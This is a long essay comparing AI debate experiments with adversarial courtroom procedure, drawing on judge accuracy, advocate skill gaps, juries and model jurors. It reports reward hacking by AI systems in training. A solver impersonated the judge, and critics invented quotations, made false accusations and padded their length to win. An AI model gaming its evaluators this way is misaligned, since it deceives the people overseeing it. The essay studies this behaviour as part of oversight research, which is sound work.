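Training a model is closer to how lawyers learn over a career than choosing among its drafts is. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic. Versions of its Claude 2 model were rewarded in training for writing opening statements that convinced a judge, using QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The debaters became more persuasive, but when both sides were equally good, there was no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the researchers trained the judge on correct answers. A judge that received the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge was apparently learning to use the debates.

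Arnesen and colleagues did find a link between better advocacy and judge accuracy. They trained a debater by having it argue against a copy of itself. It produced two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Nobody told the debater which answer was correct. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the course of training, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). When the researchers used similar training for consultants, which argue without an opponent, the judge became no more accurate.

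After training, the debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches. The consultant seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers also tested debaters and consultants with a new judge, a version of GPT-4o with no training in judging debates. The debaters who did best with the original judge were almost exactly those who did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

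In dual consultancy, which had been nearly as accurate as debate, training the consultants further did not make the judge more accurate either. Greater skill helped only when the advocates had gained it by arguing against an opponent. If lawyers resemble these models, a lawyer who has spent years facing capable opponents may have learned something more useful to a factfinder than one who has mainly argued unopposed. This is a guess based on results from small models and one model judge.

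### Learning to press the judge

A debater who faces an opponent still has an incentive to exploit the judge. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic largely kept the solver from fooling the weaker judge. Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained text impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of the problems right with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic's larger benefit was that the solver's accuracy held up as training continued.

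The critics also developed tricks. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer ones. The researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer to keep the contest balanced. They acknowledge that the cap may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even within the limit, critics learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. With an especially weak judge, they invented quotations, made false accusations and put their claims in bold or capital letters.

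Instructions did little to restrain the critic. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like a critic told simply to attack, because both received the same reward for winning. Lawyers also have a professional duty to be candid, while their clients pay them to win. But lawyers who breach that duty can lose their licence, whereas the critic's only risk in making a false accusation was that the judge would notice it.

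The researchers also tried rewarding a critic when the judge reached the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, even though a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. Persuading a judge of the truth was a different skill from recognising it. A lawyer with a true but complicated case may face the same difficulty, and a word limit or a short hearing could make it worse.

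### When only one side has the better advocate

In all these training experiments, a single model played both sides, so the gains in accuracy came from matches between equals. The complaint about rich and poor litigants concerns unequal matches. The debater trained by Arnesen and colleagues won 82.5% of its contests against the version of itself from before this training. When both sides had the training, the judge's accuracy rose by four points. The training helped a debater facing an untrained opponent much more than it helped the judge. A litigant likewise has good reason to pay for a better lawyer even if doing so does little to make the verdict more accurate.

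To rate debaters, Khan and colleagues ran many uneven matches and published the win rates. In one match, GPT-4 Turbo, choosing from 32 drafts, faced GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing from eight, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge sided with the stronger debater 82% of the time. Each debater had the correct answer in half of the debates. Even if the stronger debater won every debate in which it had the correct answer, it must have won 64% of the others, because the two rates average 82%. In that best case for the judge's accuracy, the judge was right in all the debates where the stronger debater had the correct answer and in 36% of the rest, or 68% overall.

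In a more lopsided match, Claude 2.1 with critiques beat an unaided GPT-3.5 Turbo 86.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it won at least 73% of the debates in which it argued for the false side.

So a sufficiently better advocate can usually win even when it is wrong, at least with this judge. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may have favoured debaters similar to itself, but two other judges also preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first match, in 75% and 70% of debates. Those win rates are too low to guarantee that the stronger debater won most of the debates in which it was wrong. It may have won as few as 49% of them with one judge and 39% with the other. The gaps in skill were also extreme, and the weaker side often bungled its quotations. When GPT-4 Turbo debated itself, the side choosing from 16 drafts beat the side choosing from four only 53% of the time.

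The rating formula shows how a skill gap interacts with the advantage of arguing the true side. The model judge's 76% accuracy when the advocates are equally skilled corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the honest side. We can assume that this lead is the same for everyone and that one advocate is 200 points stronger than the other.

- If the stronger advocate has the truth, the leads add up to 400 points and the truth wins 91% of the time.
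- If the weaker advocate has the truth, the leads cancel out and the truth wins 50% of the time.

When each advocate argues the true side in half the cases, the judge is right about 70% of the time, down from 76%. This average drop understates the harm to the weaker party in cases where that party is right. In criminal trials, the weaker party is usually the defendant. If the prosecution always had this 200-point advantage, the court would convict 91% of guilty defendants and half of innocent ones. Its verdicts would still be correct 87% of the time if nine in ten defendants were guilty. These figures illustrate the formula, not any real court, and they leave out the burden of proof, which is meant to protect the innocent.

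Radhakrishnan found more direct evidence that unequal skill hurts accuracy. The judge's accuracy was "quite seriously impacted" by the difference between the debaters' ratings. The judge with the most training handled this difference notably better, though it still had room to improve. This suggests that a court could limit the effects of unequal lawyers by improving the factfinder as well as the weaker lawyer.

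The judge's access to the facts may matter too. In the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the choice of debater affected verdicts more when the text was hidden from the judge than when the judge could see the whole problem. The researchers suggest that judges rely more on the debaters when they can't get the information elsewhere. Jurors who rely on two lawyers to learn what happened at the junction are closer to the judge who couldn't see the text. If the comparison holds, a gap in skill between the lawyers should distort the verdict in the driver's case less when there is clear footage of the collision.

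### Defence lawyers in Philadelphia

Lawyers are usually hard to compare by their results, because defendants with strong cases or more money may end up with different lawyers. Philadelphia, however, assigned about one in five poor defendants charged with murder to its public defenders almost at random, and the rest received private lawyers appointed by the court. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the outcomes in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). Relative to appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62%, and their expected time in prison by 24%.

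Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers, who attributed the difference partly to preparation. Appointed lawyers often worked alone, and their pay was low and structured in a way that gave them little reason to prepare thoroughly. They also depended on judges for appointments, and those judges might prefer quick trials. Public defenders worked in teams and had access to investigators. Preparation is more like the debaters' search for quotations than like eloquence, although the comparison of outcomes can't separate the effects of preparation from those of eloquence.

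The Philadelphia results strongly support the claim that a defendant's lawyer can change the outcome. They do not reveal which outcomes were correct, because nobody had an independent record of who was guilty. Public defenders may have saved innocent people from conviction, won acquittals for murderers, or persuaded courts and prosecutors to settle on a lesser charge that fitted the facts better. Near-random assignment does support one further inference. The two groups should have contained about the same proportion of people guilty of murder, so some defendants must have escaped a murder conviction with one kind of lawyer who would have received one with the other. For each of them, one of the two results would have been factually wrong. (It may still have been legally proper, since a court should acquit a guilty person when the proof is too weak.)

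The AI results cannot show which of the real defendants were guilty, but they help to show why that matters. If the appointed lawyers were weaker than the prosecutors they faced, the public defenders made the contest more equal. In the imaginary court above, giving the defence 200 more points would cut the share of innocent defendants convicted from 50% to 24%. It would also cut the share of guilty defendants convicted from 91% to 76%, and because most defendants there are guilty, the court's overall accuracy would fall from 87% to 76%. Someone who counted only correct verdicts would prefer the court with the weaker defence lawyers, but someone who thought it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one could reasonably prefer the other.

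## The judge's ability and access to the evidence

A court that cannot make the lawyers equal can still try to improve the factfinder's ability or access to the evidence. In the driver's case, it could replace the jurors with an experienced judge, who may be better at noticing a weak argument. Or it could keep the jurors and let them read the investigators' file, so that they depend less on what the lawyers choose to present.

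In legal systems, the judge's ability and access to the evidence tend to vary together. In the two models that Damaska described, jurors start the trial knowing nothing about the case, while a professional judge has already read the dossier. If one of these courts reached more accurate verdicts, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the judge's training or the dossier. Similarly, when a judge chooses the wrong answer in the debate experiments with hidden QuALITY stories, the judge may have reasoned badly or may never have seen the decisive page.

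### Four judges and nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the judge's ability and access to the evidence separately. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave the judge a choice between the correct answer and one wrong answer. For three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, and software checked the passages they quoted. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

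In the main experiments, the debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma 7B was by far the weakest of these, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally able.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of question. The researchers warn that this is a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The direct baseline is a harder test, since a judge who does no better after a debate than alone has gained nothing from the debaters. This is how debate compared with the direct baseline on the written questions:

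| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No detectable difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the article was hidden, because the debaters supplied passages the judge could not otherwise see. The benefit was small or absent when the judge could see everything, since the debaters could then offer only reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from copies of itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no detectable difference on them (p = 0.11).

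The researchers also examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly although it could see the whole problem. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error itself, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and half of the errors in these came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit the wrong answer.

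Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding did not help and often lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges were replacing the debaters' good reasoning with their own worse reasoning. But in the 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judges who benefited from a critic nearly always worked through the problem themselves. Newer models may reason well enough for this to help. All the models in the 2024 experiment are now well behind the best available, so the table is a poor guide to what any current model would gain from a debate.

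### The hidden article and the case file

On the three collections with articles, every judge did best when it was given the article without any arguments. This was true even of Gemma 7B, which had gained nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even weak judges use information best when they get it directly.

A judge who sees only quoted passages is roughly like a juror in an adversarial trial, who learns what the parties choose to present, while one who reads the article is more like an inquisitorial judge with the dossier. If the comparison held, the result would support giving even untrained jurors the dossier.

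But the article is a better source than any dossier. The experimenters know that it contains what a reader needs to answer the question, and nobody with a stake in the answer wrote it. A dossier contains only officials' summaries. If the officer who interviewed the shopkeeper never asked about glasses, the file will not mention them. Reading a dossier may therefore be more like reading a long statement from a consultant than like reading the source. Jurors get more than quotations, because they hear the shopkeeper testify and see the shopkeeper's response to hostile questions, although no software checks that the testimony is true.

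An inquisitorial judge reads the dossier and also hears the lawyers, but in the 2024 experiment the judges who read the article heard no debate. The results support showing the factfinder a complete and reliable record where one exists, such as footage of the junction, but the experiment did not test whether the lawyers' arguments would then add anything. The closest evidence on that question is mixed. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help people who had limited time with the story, while Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped some model judges who could see the whole problem.

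### When one side chooses what to argue

Prosecutors normally charge people they believe to be guilty, and the defence then has to oppose the charge. Kenton and colleagues used a version of open debate with the same structure. One debater defends the answer it would have given by itself, and the other must defend the opposite answer. Open consultancy has no opponent, so it resembles a trial with no defence lawyer.

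For these protocols, the researchers reused sessions with assigned sides instead of running new ones. They selected those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was correct for 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of the questions with images.

Without an opponent, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Whether this exchange improves accuracy depends on how often the first speaker is right. Let *c* be that share, *a*₁ the judge's accuracy when the first speaker is right, and *a*₀ the judge's accuracy when the first speaker is wrong. Then the judge's overall accuracy is

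*A* = *c* *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) *a*₀

A one-percentage-point drop in *a*₁ cancels out a gain of about seven points in *a*₀ if *c* is 88%, but only about two and a half if *c* is 71%. This helps explain why, on the hidden-article questions, judges caught fewer of the model's mistakes with open consultancy than with open debate but were still more accurate overall. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, and the weaker judges did worse with debate.

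Likewise, if the imaginary court where nine in ten defendants are guilty believed every prosecutor, it would be right 90% of the time but would convict every innocent defendant. Anyone who uses this experiment to defend the second advocate has to give extra weight to the cases where the prosecutor is wrong. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that, with AI, the judge's most important task may be to notice when the stronger model is mistaken, because training on the judge's verdicts could otherwise reinforce the mistake.

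### People and models as judges of the same debates

The 2024 experiment had no human judges, but Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and the judge had to choose between a true statement and a plausible false one. For example, one question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s paired the true statement that the government banned them with the false statement that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable.

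The researchers analysed one judgment from each of 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Participants chose a statement, went through three rounds of argument or questioning, and chose again. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance.

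The debate group started below 50%, so some improvement might have come from bad guessers guessing again. The published percentages make it possible to work out who changed their minds:

| Protocol | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

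After a debate, people who had started with the right answer switched much less often than those who had started with the wrong one, which suggests they weren't merely guessing again. The consultant changed more minds, but people switched about as often whether they had started right or wrong. It also raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

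The human results are still modest. With groups of this size, the difference between the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. Even 57.6% is far below the 88% that human judges reached in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the debaters could quote verified passages from a story. The debaters in the new experiment had no such passages, so people had to decide which of two fluent speakers to believe about an unfamiliar subject.

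The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Three small open-source models became less accurate, but the decline was significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

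People therefore gained more from debate than most models did, but they did not end up more accurate. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21 points higher than people who had just read a debate. The models' training data probably included many of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found when articles were hidden from the judge.

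Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma 3 4B started with more correct answers than the human judges but lost many of them, while the judges gained some. Knowing about a subject and weighing an argument about it seem to be different abilities. If so, ranking factfinders from weak to strong on a single scale won't predict how much each will gain from a debate.

### Lay and professional factfinders

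Stronger model judges tended to be more accurate than weaker ones under every protocol. This would favour professional judges over jurors if the two differ in the way stronger and weaker models do. The errors on the logic puzzles support the same conclusion, since a good objection doesn't help a factfinder who can't follow it.

But the models differed in general ability, whereas professional judges differ from jurors mainly in legal training and trial experience. Neither necessarily helps anyone decide whether a shopkeeper could see a traffic light from across the street. An engineer on the jury might estimate the car's speed better than the judge. None of these experiments compared professional judges with lay people, so they offer no direct evidence for choosing one over the other.

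Experience does not always make judges attend more closely to what legally matters, either. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 American federal judges to decide an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. Each judge received a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation work or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that had no bearing on the legal question. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and they did not detectably follow the precedent. Law students given the same case followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no detectable effect on their decisions.

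Posner and Saran do not think the students were better judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule when applying it would have bad results, and lawyers disagree about whether they should. The sample of judges was also small. The appeal concerned a question of law, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fact-finding.

Changing the factfinder may also change how the advocates argue. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) contrasts continental courts, where argument centres on legal rules, with jury trials, where lawyers turn to storytelling and emotional persuasion. A lawyer who knows that a professional judge will decide the driver's case may leave out the speech about the grieving family and spend the time on the shopkeeper's line of sight. Kenton and colleagues tested different judges but gave the debaters no chance to learn what worked on each one, so their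 experiments could not detect a benefit of this kind.

### One judge or several

Juries also differ from single judges in having several members. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure in any of the human experiments.

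Most of that improvement came from the debate. Taken one by one, the same 216 people gained 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for the groups. A simple formula shows where the rest could come from. If three judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 45%, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, but when *p* is 58%, the majority is right 61.9% of the time. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members if they are usually wrong, and more accurate if they are usually right. A debate that raises the average voter's accuracy from below 50% to above it therefore helps a group more than it helps an individual.

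Larger groups would do even better if their members made mistakes independently. With eleven such judges, each right 58% of the time, the majority would be right about 71% of the time. But a misleading argument that persuades one juror will probably persuade others. In the experiments with model judges, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Many of those panels consisted of copies of a single model, which would tend to make the same mistakes.

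Jurors also talk to each other before they vote. In another version of the human experiment, small groups discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. There was no sign that talking helped, but a few minutes of typed conversation is a poor substitute for a jury's deliberation.

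Wu notes that a criminal jury in the United States must reach a unanimous verdict. Carro and colleagues tested forced agreement only with models, using panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given different beliefs about the topic. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority 5%. When agreement was not required, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong.

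Discussion had a different effect on panels that mixed several models. It raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when they had seven members and no requirement to agree. The researchers had also given these judges varied personal backgrounds, so either the backgrounds or the mixture of models could have caused the improvement.

If people behave at all like these panels, discussion would be more likely to lead jurors with similar views into error than jurors with mixed views. The result is a weaker argument against requiring unanimous verdicts, because that requirement exists partly to let one juror with doubts prevent a criminal conviction. The experiment counted every wrong answer equally, so it had no equivalent of this protection.

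### Can models stand in for human judges?

Many findings about debate come from experiments with model judges, because models can judge thousands of debates cheaply. Elasky and colleagues list some well-known weaknesses of these judges, which tend to favour answers because of their position, their length or their resemblance to the model's own writing. Kenton and colleagues found that the preference for one position was often stronger in debates than in other protocols. Experimenters can keep this preference from distorting their results by randomising the order of the answers. Other differences between models and people are harder to correct for, and researchers in law and psychology have looked for them by giving models cases that people had already judged.

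Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal 100 times. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the law students had. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the federal judges had upheld it about 40% of the time. The model still did not respond to sympathy when told that real judges do. Of 14 further runs, most on newer models, 12 produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges'. Posner and Saran advise researchers who study judges experimentally to keep using professional judges.

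GPT-4o could not take in the full trial judgment and precedent, so it worked from its own summaries, which may have contributed to the difference. Some of the newer models that read the full documents did respond to the defendant's character, though not always in the same direction as the judges.

Simulated jurors have not matched real ones closely either. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury study about a sexual assault with three models. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, compared with 59% for people, but returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models apparently had a higher threshold for convicting. Most debate experiments would miss this difference, because the judge only decides which of two answers is right and is given no standard of proof.

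Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared three models with hundreds of people who had rated, from 0 to 10, how incriminating various confessions were. The researchers told each model to answer as a juror with a particular participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. Individual people differed from the human average by about 2.0 points. The models' average errors ranged from 2.5 points for GPT-4.1 to 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's ratings were on average 2.3 points too low and Gemini's 0.8 points too high. Adding more simulated jurors would not remove such a consistent error. Training an open-source model on the human ratings reduced the errors.

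The choice of model can even reverse a finding. Wu had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant, and collected 432,000 decisions. The statement usually changed nothing, which Wu compares to research suggesting that most human jurors make up their minds early. When it did have an effect, the direction varied by model. On average, five models became more lenient after reading the statement and 15 became harsher, so a study using only one model could have reported either result. Wu did not give the same cases to people, so there is no way to tell which models were closer to human jurors.

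Whether model judges respond to debate as people do seems to depend on what the judge can see. When Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges, both people and models were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy and least accurate with the direct baseline. When Carro and colleagues used general-knowledge questions instead, people improved after debate but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Two experiments are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest more caution about model judges that may already know the answer. Even with the story hidden, people were right more often than the model, so a model judge's accuracy is a poor estimate of how often a human factfinder would be right.

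## The judge's prior beliefs and openness to rhetoric

A capable juror with a clear view of the evidence can still get the driver's case wrong, either by deciding before the first witness that motorists who kill pedestrians are usually at fault or by siding with whichever lawyer sounds more like an expert. Defenders of adversarial trials have long claimed that a second advocate protects against prejudgment. It is less clear that adding an advocate protects against rhetoric, since the rhetoric comes from the advocates.

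### Fuller on judging too soon

Fuller described bias as a tendency to judge what one does not yet fully know "too swiftly in terms of the familiar." He thought an official who had to investigate a case would form a theory of it too early. Damaska, citing Fuller, explains that an inquisitorial judge who has read the dossier comes to the trial with a tentative theory. If the dossier suggests that a driver ran a red light, that theory influences which questions the judge asks. The judge is also likely to accept an answer that fits the theory more readily than one that conflicts with it. The factfinder in an adversarial trial doesn't lead the inquiry and can wait to form a theory until both sides have spoken.

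Damaska accepts that this is an advantage of adversarial procedure, but with reservations. Judges usually know about the danger, which reduces it somewhat, and in 1975 even experimental psychologists described it largely from intuition. Continental lawyers compare a judge who has formed a tentative theory from the dossier to a scientist with a hypothesis, who can remain impartial as long as the hypothesis stays open to correction. Their main remedy has been to shorten the dossier so that nobody could reach a final opinion by reading it.

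A judge may expect guilt before opening the dossier. Damaska quotes Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who remarked that judges grow used to seeing criminals and are generally prejudiced against the accused. Taking the investigation away from such a judge would not remove this expectation, so something that happens in court would have to correct it. Experimenters have mostly studied this kind of prejudgment, because they can implant an expectation or recruit people who already have one.

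### Fifty facts about a tavern fight

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation counteracts an expectation of guilt. In Damaska's account of the experiment, college students had to decide whether a defendant who had used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 designed to suggest that the force was justified and 25 designed to suggest that it was not.

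Some student judges heard the statements from two people, one at a table marked "prosecution" who read the damaging statements and one at a table marked "defense" who read the favourable ones. Others heard one person read all fifty statements, still sorted into the same two groups. The researchers had led half of the students to expect the defendant to be guilty.

The number of presenters made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts of students without this expectation, but significantly more of those with it found the defendant guilty when one person presented everything. This difference was largest partway through, when the students had heard only the damaging statements. The facts were the same whoever read them, so students who heard two presenters may have held back because they knew that the speaker was a prosecutor and that the defence had still to reply. That would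 fit Fuller's idea that two advocates keep judgment suspended.

Damaska did not dispute the findings, but he denied that they showed which procedure better finds the truth. The students had no reason to doubt any of the fifty statements. They heard no witnesses and only had to decide whether the agreed facts amounted to self-defence. He thought this was more like hearing closing arguments than hearing evidence, and inquisitorial courts also let both sides make closing arguments. The students who heard a single presenter were as passive as the others, whereas an inquisitorial judge asks the questions.

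The experiment also had no independently established answer to whether the defendant's use of force was lawful, so the students who followed their implanted expectation may have been right and those who resisted it wrong. Damaska agreed that a procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should produce fewer false convictions. But it may also produce more false acquittals, and he insisted that reducing false convictions and reducing the total number of errors are separate aims.

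Damaska was also suspicious of the even split between the statements. He compared the students to Buridan's donkey, which cannot move from between two equal haystacks without a push. An expectation of guilt could tip a perfectly balanced case but matter much less in a lopsided one. He thought the effect might even have disappeared if the researchers had told the students to acquit unless they were sure beyond reasonable doubt.

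### Adding a known answer

Damaska proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. Either a judge or two opposing lawyers would then question them, and the researchers would compare the judge's findings with the list. Some judges would first watch other clips designed to give them a preconception. AI debate experimenters establish the ground truth more easily, by using questions whose answers they already know.

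Ground truth matters here because a prior belief may be correct. Damaska recalls that when Jack Ruby went on trial, continental lawyers were puzzled by the American insistence on jurors who knew nothing about the case. Millions of people had watched on television as he shot Lee Harvey Oswald. A procedure that made those viewers doubt what they had seen would have reduced the influence of their prior beliefs and made their judgments less accurate.

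An answer key lets an experimenter tell whether judges are giving up mistaken beliefs or correct ones. Carro and colleagues, for example, could see that debate mainly corrected wrong answers, while consultancy unsettled both right and wrong ones. The tavern experiment could not have distinguished these two effects.

It also helps to distinguish a strong starting belief from unfair treatment of the evidence. A judge who follows the rules of probability updates a belief like this:

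odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × *L*

*L* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is true and *L* is 3. A judge who starts out 40% confident in the claim has odds of 2 to 3, which the evidence raises to 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which rise to 1 to 3, or 25%, so this judge still gives the wrong answer. Both have weighed the evidence correctly. Fuller worries that the more doubtful judge will also underestimate *L*, because the evidence conflicts with a theory the judge already holds.

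### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical views. The judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change with the help of either an AI debate or a single AI consultant. They were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects. Debate also improved their calibration.

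Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most, improving their accuracy by up to 15.2% on the claims about COVID-19. Sceptical judges who had started out misjudging claims most needed correcting, and they also moved towards the truth, but their accuracy improved by only 4.7%. Their improvement is still better evidence than the tavern experiment could provide, because Rahman and colleagues could check that the sceptics were moving in the right direction.

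The sceptics may have weighed the arguments fairly and still gained less because, like the judge who starts at 10% in the example above, they needed more evidence before changing their answers. The 15.2% is also the largest gain for mainstream judges, so the usual difference between the groups may be smaller.

Opinions about vaccines or the climate are often part of a person's politics. A juror's suspicion of a driver they have never met is probably easier to change, so the results for sceptics may underestimate how much a defence lawyer can reduce it. The results seem more relevant to general beliefs that jurors bring to many cases, such as the belief that police officers do not lie.

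Rahman and colleagues also asked AI models to judge the claims. Models with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for models without personas. The models with personas were more accurate than the people they were supposed to resemble, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to study prejudiced jurors by simulating them.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

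In most debate experiments the judge has no reason to favour either answer at the start. A juror in a criminal trial, however, knows that the police and the prosecutor believe the defendant is guilty, and may reasonably assume that they are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, created a similar situation with an AI model. They told 192 people that the model was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was correct on three of the four.

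All participants first guessed the answer, then questioned the model freely and answered again. Half of them also read an argument for each of the two possible answers before questioning the model. The researchers hoped that reading both arguments would reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. Earlier psychological research had found that people are less prone to this bias when they have to consider the opposite view.

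Participants were right 55% of the time before they used the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but those who had read both did not improve significantly more.

The arguments made people defer less to the model. The average shift towards the model's answer would have taken someone from 50% confidence in it to 83% without the arguments, and to 74% with them. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). But their final probabilities were less accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes.

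As in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, catching the first speaker's mistakes adds little to overall accuracy when that speaker is usually right. Even a small drop in accuracy on the questions the speaker gets right can cancel the gain.

Participants questioning the model reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In 20 others, the model supported the right answer this time. Careful questioning can therefore correct errors even when nobody argues the other side, but participants left most of them uncorrected.

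In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. These people resembled Fuller's official, because they started with a theory and went looking for evidence about it. The result supports his account of the danger but is weaker evidence about his remedy, because the researchers didn't compare them with people who heard two advocates instead of investigating.

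### Rhetoric in detective stories

An opponent can bring out neglected facts, but a judge may still be swayed by how the advocates present them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people which of two suspects was guilty, a question close to that of a criminal trial. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom the researchers chose because many readers of the original story had suspected them.

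The judges read six speeches instead of the story itself. Each side described the scene, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked, but the researchers told them not to invent any. As in the tavern experiment, one weakness is that the judges had no witnesses to doubt. But they had to infer a fact, and the researchers knew the right answer.

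The researchers then had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept returning to its opening facts and organised the rest of the argument around them.
- **Verbosity:** the debater used more words and added a further supporting reason.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
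- **Jargon:** the debater used technical or legalistic language that added no information.

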